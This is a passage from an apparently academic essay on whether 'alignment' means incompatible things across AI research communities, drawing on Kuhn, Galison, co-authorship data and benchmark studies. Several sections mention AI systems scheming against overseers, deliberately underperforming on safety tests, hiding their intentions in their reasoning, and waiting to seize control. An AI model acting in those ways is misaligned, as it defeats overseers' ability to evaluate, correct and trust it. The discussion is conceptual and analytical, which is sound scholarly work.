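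InstructGPT's sense of "alignment" belongs under task reliability, where aligning a system means making it better at its tasks. Reliability isn't enough for social judiciousness, since a recommender system can increase clicks as its designers wished and still leave its users addicted or polarized. Jha and colleagues also distinguish harm caused by biased or unreliable training data from harm caused by malicious users. They discuss facial recognition software that worked badly on darker-skinned people. Better data might correct that fault but could also make the software more effective for police who treat those people unfairly.

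Researchers who care about takeover avoidance treat a very capable system as a possible adversary that would have a reason to hide its objective until nobody could stop it. Much of their experimental work studies a substitute for that objective, such as the apparent preferences of current models.

### Where the aims pull apart

Jha and colleagues defend two claims about tradeoffs, one of which is that people who fear different sources of harm will want different things from the same model. Some harms come from incompetence, as when crime-prediction software learns biased associations. Others come from competence that serves the wrong purpose, and an AI takeover would be the extreme case.

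The main example is a method that makes language models hallucinate less (state fewer falsehoods as fact). Someone worried about misinformation would call this progress, but someone worried about AI takeover may object unless developers add specific countermeasures. A more competent model that better understands its own situation may also be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately doing badly in safety tests.

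The other proposition is that tensions arise from how much of a system's behaviour people evaluate. Jha and colleagues use "positive alignment" to mean the properties we want a system to have, and "negative alignment" to mean the absence of those we don't want. Testing a model on a fixed set of mathematical problems is much easier than checking every way it might go wrong, so developers can improve positive alignment while worsening negative alignment. For example, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had higher hallucination rates than the earlier GPT-4.5. Similarly, training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable may teach it to hide its intentions.

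In a footnote, they suggest that logic alone can't express this distinction. Let $D_a$ mean that the AI does $a$, and $W_a$ that its developers want it to. They write positive and negative alignment as

$$\forall a\,(D_a \to W_a) \quad \text{and} \quad \forall a\,(\neg W_a \to \neg D_a),$$

which are equivalent. But a machine that never does anything satisfies both formulas, so the first one hardly captures what people mean by a helpful system. That would be $\forall a\,(W_a \to D_a)$, which doesn't follow from the others. A model that answers every question its developers want answered, and also invents citations, satisfies this formula and violates the other two. The distinction is therefore easier to defend than Jha and colleagues suggest.

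### Competing aims and competing kinds

Jha and colleagues argue that the three aims are incompatible, like "red all over" and "green all over", and not merely different, like "red" and "square". If a change to a model helps one aim and harms another, they argue, no single ideal can unify the two. If the aims merely differed, Andersen's objection would apply, and the researchers who pursue them would be no more at odds than volcanologists and immunologists.

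This would help a defender of Kuhn, but the comparison seems too strong. Nothing can be both red all over and green all over, but a model could do its tasks well without worsening any social trend or optimizing for anything harmful. The aims compete because some methods that serve one set back another. Kuhn's principle requires a clash of expectations, whereas the researchers disagree about what to do with a model.

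The hallucination example may not involve a trade-off between two sorts of alignment. By the definition of takeover avoidance, misalignment depends on what a model optimizes for, and a model that hallucinates less may optimize for exactly what it did before. It could, however, do more damage if it were misaligned. Someone who fears a takeover therefore has a reason to oppose the change, but not to call the model less aligned.

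Jha and colleagues also answer critics who think the whole disagreement is about values. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other aims first must think a takeover implausible, which would make the disagreement about facts. This is true of many people, but someone could think a takeover fairly likely and still work on present harms because she believes she can do more about them.

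A more modest objection is that the aims rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several aims, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or letting outsiders evaluate models. They reply that evaluators still have to choose what to look for. An official worried about demographic bias may end up with an audit of whether a model can copy itself. This is a good reason to be clear about what "alignment" means, but it doesn't show that the aims often conflict.

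They offer no data on how often that happens. They answer this complaint by saying that researchers must separate the concepts before measuring tradeoffs between them. They suggest measuring, for example, how often methods that reduce hallucination also improve the abilities a model would need for scheming. That order is reasonable, but until someone does the measuring, we won't know how serious the competition in their main example is.

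### When ambiguity pays

In Kuhn's theory, misunderstanding is an unwanted consequence of scientists specializing. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that some people in AI benefit from it. They call polysemy "innocent" when it is only the ordinary flexibility of language. It is "strategic" when a speaker conveys different senses to different audiences, or conveys two senses to one audience and can later deny one. Strategic polysemy can be harmless, as in a pun.

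They coined the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a form of strategic polysemy that they consider common in AI. Someone uses a term that has a narrow technical definition but also brings to mind a familiar and more impressive meaning, then retreats to the definition when challenged. One of their examples is the well-known paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", whose text leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning.

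LaCroix and colleagues argue that the word "alignment" makes the public and policymakers think of moral harmony between machines and people. Developers usually measure something much narrower, such as the score a model gets from a reward model fitted to people's preferences. A company can therefore suggest that its product is ethical while committing itself only to that measurement. LaCroix and colleagues add that programmers once called unintended behaviour a bug and didn't describe it as a mismatch between human values and a machine's objectives.

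This account and Kuhn's make different predictions. If Kuhn is right, the worst confusion should arise between specialties that each use the word consistently, and it should fade as people learn each other's vocabulary. If LaCroix and colleagues are right, we would expect the same company to use the broad sense in its advertising and the narrow one in its technical reports. We would also expect the ambiguity to persist among people who understand it, and those people to be slow to adopt clearer terms wherever the vague one brings in money or attention.

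Some of the history fits the second account. Christiano and others have long had clearer terms available, and many people still just say "alignment", though habit and brevity could also explain that. The origin of the phrase fits less well, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dropped "value" to prevent a misunderstanding. LaCroix and colleagues could answer that they are describing the word's effect now, whatever the people who introduced it intended.

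LaCroix and colleagues also hold that glosslighting requires no intention to mislead, only that the misleading effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it. This makes their account more plausible but harder to test, because it could apply to a researcher who has only ever used "alignment" in one sense. A better test would be to compare what the same developers write for investors, officials and other researchers, and check whether they switch senses when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues quote headlines and company descriptions for some of the other terms they discuss, but report no such comparison for "alignment".

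Their appendix is called "A Translation Manual", which seems to conflict with the view that these words are untranslatable. It translates "alignment" as how closely a model's outputs match what developers or users prefer. That is a fair translation when "alignment" means task reliability. But a model that behaves perfectly while it waits for a chance to seize control also matches those preferences closely, so the manual doesn't cover Yudkowsky's sense of the word.

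### Doing what was asked and causing harm

Engineers who work on safety-critical systems complain that AI researchers confuse alignment with safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) classifies value alignment as a system requirement, meaning a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the people it is for. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and a system can cause harm by doing exactly what those people wanted.

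In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, one system requirement is to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reaches its lane but makes cyclists brake hard meets the system requirement but not the safety requirement. Khlaaf thinks the confusion has let developers neglect safety, because they can call it a safety measure to make a system do what they intended. Developers would still need to assess risks if they wrote good values into the specification, since a system designed to follow good values can also do harm.

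*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) repeats the complaint and objects that researchers base their measures of alignment on hypothetical scenarios instead of the hazards of a particular use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work to make a similar case for "system safety", which considers organizations as well as technology. The confusion goes back to the term's early use, when many of the people who spoke of AI alignment were trying to prevent a catastrophe. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes the original problem as making an AI aligned enough that people could safely delegate to it.

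Khlaaf's distinction is sound, but Christiano had already drawn part of it. He says an aligned assistant may fail to notice a bad side effect, so on his definition an aligned system can be unsafe. The term "AI safety" is also ambiguous. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts the view that the field consists of all research aimed at preventing harm from AI with the view that it is a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude some of that research.

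Engineers' vocabulary and alignment researchers' vocabulary can be used together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI developers write safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to justify confidence in a system's safety. It then sketches a safety case that counts "deceptive alignment", where a model hides its real objective from people, as a hazardous event. An engineer can therefore include the alignment researchers' main worry without changing what "hazard" means.

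### Qualified alignments

The table applies five standards to four cases. The entries are judgements based on the definitions.

| Case | Intent alignment (Christiano) | Task reliability | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance | Safety (Khlaaf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys apples for someone who wants oranges | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recommender increases clicks, as its designers wished, and polarizes its users | Yes, if it can be said to try | Yes | No | Yes | No |
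| A model does its tasks well while it waits for a chance to take control | No | Yes | Yes, so far | No | No |
| A car gets into its lane as specified and makes a cyclist brake hard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Several of these classes partly overlap, but they don't contrast, because "does its tasks" and "plans no takeover" answer different questions about a system. Jha and colleagues describe alignment as a relation, so a system can be aligned with one thing and not another, just as a street can run parallel to the river and not to the railway. A single language can describe both relations.

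The best candidate for a pair of incompatible laws is the disagreement over whether "a more competent model is better aligned". If "aligned" means reliable at tasks, the statement is true almost by definition, but Christiano denies that greater ability makes an assistant more aligned. This resembles Kuhn's example of the void, except that the two sides can still make the same predictions about the model, such as that it will invent fewer citations after its next round of training.

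The groups compete, but only partly in the way that Ptolemy and Copernicus did. They disagree about how likely an AI takeover is, and only one side can be right. They also compete for money, officials' attention and influence over how companies train models, as hospital departments compete for a budget without having rival theories of disease.

New words separate the senses easily. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes "aimability" for whether people can point an AI at a goal and "goalcraft" for choosing the goal. The proposal followed informal Twitter polls in which people split about evenly between these two meanings of "alignment". Grietzer (2024) complained in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, an informal forerunner of the conference paper, that the word creates bias and confusion. One reader replied that people need only say more exactly what they mean, without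 changing anyone's terminology.

Researchers can also use several qualified senses of "alignment" at once. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents representing a charity, two governments and a logistics company that have to deliver aid together after an earthquake. The agents have "objective alignment" with one another if they share the aim of delivering the aid, "human value alignment" if they put saving lives first, and "preferential alignment" if they serve their own users. These demands may conflict, for example because each government wants its own citizens helped first, but Carichon and colleagues can describe the conflict in a single vocabulary. Jha and colleagues likewise use two of their concepts in one sentence to state their research question about hallucination and scheming.

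A defender of Kuhn could point out that the qualified terms rely on other difficult words, such as "trying" and "optimization target". These words need explaining too, but the explanations don't contradict each other the way two different laws about the path of Mars would.

If everyone gave up the words "alignment", "aligned" and "misaligned", researchers would still disagree about how likely a takeover is, how much evidence a warning about future systems needs, and whether making models more accurate also makes them better at deceiving people. They would also disagree about whose wishes a model should serve and which harms to work on first. "Alignment" is therefore polysemous, and the people who use it disagree about facts, methods and priorities, but their conflicting aims don't amount to taxonomic incommensurability.

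## How separate the communities are, and how they manage to talk

Kuhn compared a specialty's lexicon to the isolating mechanisms that keep two species apart. If he was right, we should find incommensurability mainly between communities that talk mostly among themselves. Alignment researchers have some reputation for being insular in this way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), which describes an AI safety community with close networks, its own jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. But people with their own jargon may still work with outsiders, so we should also look at who writes papers with whom.

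### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. They describe safety researchers as worried about control and catastrophic risk, and ethics researchers as more worried about bias, accountability and present harms. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then judged whether safety or ethics was the main topic of each matching paper. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

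A paper counted as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list, as pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Authors were scored in the same way, and the analysis covered the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall share because each collaboration between the groups counts against both. They also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The paper's abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the results table is about authors.

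The method itself produces part of the 83.1%. People who write a paper together get the same keywords from it, which pushes them into the same group. If one author has matched only the safety list and another only the ethics list, they can't have written any of these papers together, because a joint paper would have given them both the same matches. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but this doesn't correct the problem, because shuffling also removes the resemblance between co-authors that the method creates.

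Even with randomly shuffled labels, the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 86.4% of the shortest chains. This suggests that the whole network, not just the connection between safety and ethics, depends on a few people.

Other figures also suggest a modest division. Chains of at most five collaborations connect 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. And 51% of the authors analysed were mixed.

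Co-authorship is in any case weak evidence about vocabulary. Someone who never writes with ethics researchers may read all their papers, and two co-authors may use "agent" in different senses without noticing. Nor can the keyword lists show whether the two groups mean different things by "transparency", which is on the ethics list and appears as "AI transparency" on the safety list. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If so, the communities are separate, but not for the reason Kuhn's theory gives.

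Their two groups also cut across the three traditions. A decision theorist, a machine-learning engineer and a philosopher who all worry about an AI takeover would count as safety researchers. And the twelve conferences don't include the Alignment Forum or the philosophy journals, where much of the argument about "agent", "goal" and "reward" has taken place.

Researchers can also miss each other's work simply because they use different words. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) found that biologists who simulate many interacting individuals form largely distinct communities with different terminology. It can't explain why the communities are separate, but it points out that different terms make relevant papers harder to find. Similarly, someone who searches for "specification gaming" may miss a paper on "reward hacking" that they would have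 understood.

### Who knows which words

A better test of Kuhn's claim would compare what the same word means on alignment forums and in machine-learning papers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides partial evidence. Field asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics and about a tenth of them safety researchers, how well they knew various terms. According to the results table, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which is inconsistent with the table. For "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, 77% had never heard of the term or had only heard the name. The safety researchers knew the alignment terms better than the other experts did but were somewhat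 less familiar with the machine-learning ones.

Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. More importantly, not knowing a term is different from being unable to translate it. "Instrumental convergence" is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. An expert who has never heard the phrase can quickly understand that. Kuhn was concerned with words that both communities know but use differently.

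Uses of a term also vary within communities. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) examined 281 papers on alignment by language-processing researchers. The annotators began with 25 labels for what these papers were trying to align models with, and a barrier between traditions can't explain that variety within one field.

Many of the people in these disputes also work in more than one tradition. Turner was trained in reinforcement learning theory and argues about agency, while Chalmers, a philosopher, has proposed a project for machine-learning researchers. Kuhn's theory allows for such bilinguals, but the more of them a field has, the less its different lexicons can isolate researchers from one another.

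### Restating a claim for another tradition

According to Roytburg and Miller, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restates the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in another tradition's terms. They connect its problem of "negative side effects" with Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them. They also connect "scalable oversight" with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence, and "reward hacking" with Yudkowsky's scenarios of machines that deceive people in pursuit of a goal.

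The restatement kept the idea that a system can do harm by achieving exactly the objective it was given, and it let people study the problem with simple robots. But it left out the machine's superior intelligence and its deception, since a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess isn't deceiving anyone. Machine-learning researchers can describe what is missing in their own terms. They can say that a policy might behave well until its overseers can no longer correct it, and later papers do say such things. *Concrete Problems* left this out because it was about nearer and simpler accidents.

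Orseau and colleagues restated Dennett's intentional stance as a comparison of two probabilities. They kept his idea of treating a system as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour best. They had to add a list of possible goals, which Dennett never needed, and they dropped his account of what beliefs and desires are, because the calculation works without it. Philosophers who think that wants are inner causes will object that the restatement leaves out the important part, but they would object to Dennett's original for the same reason.

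Bowling and colleagues put Sutton's reward hypothesis into the language of decision theory. They interpreted Sutton's "goals and purposes" as preferences among histories, which made the hypothesis precise enough to prove when it holds. But two people can have the same preferences among histories for different reasons, so this version leaves out purposes in Anscombe's sense, which depend on how people would explain what they are doing. This matters only if Sutton meant to include such purposes.

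Each restatement lost something, and we can say in English what it lost. Kuhn did the same for Aristotle's "motion" and didn't count it as translation, so this alone doesn't refute him. Stronger evidence against him is that readers of these restatements could recover what was lost without changing the meaning of "policy", "probability" or "preference".

### Trading without agreeing

In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison explained how groups can work together even if they never agree on what their words mean. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics have separate journals and meetings, and they often disagree about what exists and how to prove it. They meet Kuhn's criteria for distinct communities with incommensurable beliefs, but they still cooperate.

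Galison found a model in anthropology, in a Colombian valley where peasants buy eggs in shops owned by landowners. The landowners think of money as neutral capital. Some of the peasants believe that if a godparent secretly holds a peso note while a priest baptizes a child, the note receives the baptism and will later return to its owner with other notes. The two sides disagree about what a peso is, but they agree on how many pesos buy an egg. Galison calls the place where such exchanges happen a trading zone. Groups that trade for a long time often develop a simplified shared language, or pidgin, which may grow into a full language, or creole. He thinks physicists and engineers develop shared languages in the same way.

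His main evidence concerns the mass of the electron, a standard example of incommensurability. In the early twentieth century, Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, though they disagreed about the electron's shape. Einstein's theory made no such assumption. Kuhn held that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass could be measured in the same way only at low speeds. But experimenters measured the mass of very fast electrons by bending their paths with electric and magnetic fields, and all the theorists accepted that the results could decide between their theories. When early results went against Lorentz, he said he would have to give up his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but calculated predictions for the experiment.

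This is a good argument against the idea that incommensurable theories can't be compared. It is less damaging to Kuhn's late theory, which allows comparison and denies only full translation. It also counts against Mladenović's stronger claim that communities divided in this way cannot do science together.

In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison describes a trading zone that consisted of a single number. Around 1990, two mathematicians used a computer program to count the curves of a certain type on a surface and got 2,682,549,425. Physicists studying string theory got 317,206,375 by a method the mathematicians could not understand. The mathematicians then found an error in their program, corrected it and got the physicists' number. After that, each group had a reason to learn what the other was doing, and they began to write papers together.

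Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading Zones Revisited*, argue that simplified languages are one of many ways separate communities communicate. Alignment researchers seem to need these languages less than Galison's physicists did, because so many already know more than one vocabulary.

### Are benchmarks a trading zone?

A benchmark, or standard test with a score, looks like a natural trading zone for alignment, because people who disagree about what "alignment" means can still compare two models' scores. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from MLCommons, describes a standard set of hazards as the first step towards "building a common language". Roytburg and Miller also recommend shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups of people fairly.

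However, a trade works only if both sides agree on what they are exchanging. The mathematicians and the string theorists knew they were calculating the same number. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, found that familiar names for scores often hide incompatible definitions, different kinds of judge and different ways of combining results. Two tests might both report how often a model gives "unsafe" answers, but if one counts forbidden words and the other uses a second model to judge the answers, their scores are not directly comparable.

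Shared experiments are more promising. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, people with different ideas of a goal could all see the agent run past it. The communities can also easily share Turner's prediction about reward, because he said what behaviour would count against it. An experimenter can test the prediction without deciding what it means to want something, and a philosopher who accepts the result doesn't have to agree that the system wants anything.

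A word may also lose its associations when communities trade it. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, borrowed "mesa-optimizer" without most of the worry that came with it. Galison thinks people are good at this sort of simplification. It becomes risky only if readers bring the old associations back to the word.

### A standard vocabulary

The opposite remedy is to agree on definitions. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts from industry, government and civil society what the field of AI security should do first. A standard taxonomy of terms came ninth for cost-effectiveness but wasn't among the ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues point out that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers or the effects of AI on national security, and that "alignment" can be with one user or with the values of society. They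 fear that researchers, funders and officials who use such words differently will miss chances to work together. They propose a regularly updated glossary, workshops, surveys of how different communities use the terms, and tests of whether the new definitions help readers.

The case for a common vocabulary is strongest in law. If a statute requires developers to test a model's "alignment", developers need to know whether to look for invented citations or for plans to escape control. The idea also has support in research on interdisciplinary work. Holbrook (2013), in *What is interdisciplinary communication?*, reports that Julie Thompson Klein, the leading scholar of the subject, responded to the more than 100 definitions of "desertification" by calling for a common vocabulary.

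Kuhn would have doubted that this was possible. Galison quotes him as saying that comparing two theories point by point requires a language into which at least their observable consequences can be translated without loss, and that philosophers have given up hope of such an ideal language. Holbrook contrasts Klein's ideal with a view he attributes to Kuhn and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, that one has to learn another discipline's language from the inside, which takes time. MacIntyre compared mere translation to using a phrasebook, which lets a traveller assent to a sentence but not make new ones. A glossary has the same limitation. An engineer can learn from it that a utility function represents preferences, but she may have to work through a few examples before she sees why adding a constant to every utility leaves those preferences unchanged.

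For this reason we shouldn't expect too much of a glossary, though we could still write one. Kuhn's other objection, that a campaign for unity might slow the sciences down, seems more serious here. If a standards body had adopted the 2016 definition of "reward hacking", which ignores motives, Turner would have had a harder time explaining that a model which cheats on tests may not care about reward. Definitions also go out of date. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) noted that people increasingly used "reinforcement learning" for any AI system designed to act autonomously towards a goal. In that sense, reinforcement learning produces agents almost by definition, whereas Turner regards whether it does as an open empirical question.

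Gekker and colleagues anticipate much of this. They warn that standardizing too early can suppress useful diversity, and they want to record disagreements that better definitions can't resolve. When a term has several definitions in use, their glossary would list them and explain where each belongs. This would help newcomers learn the different vocabularies without requiring anyone to give theirs up.
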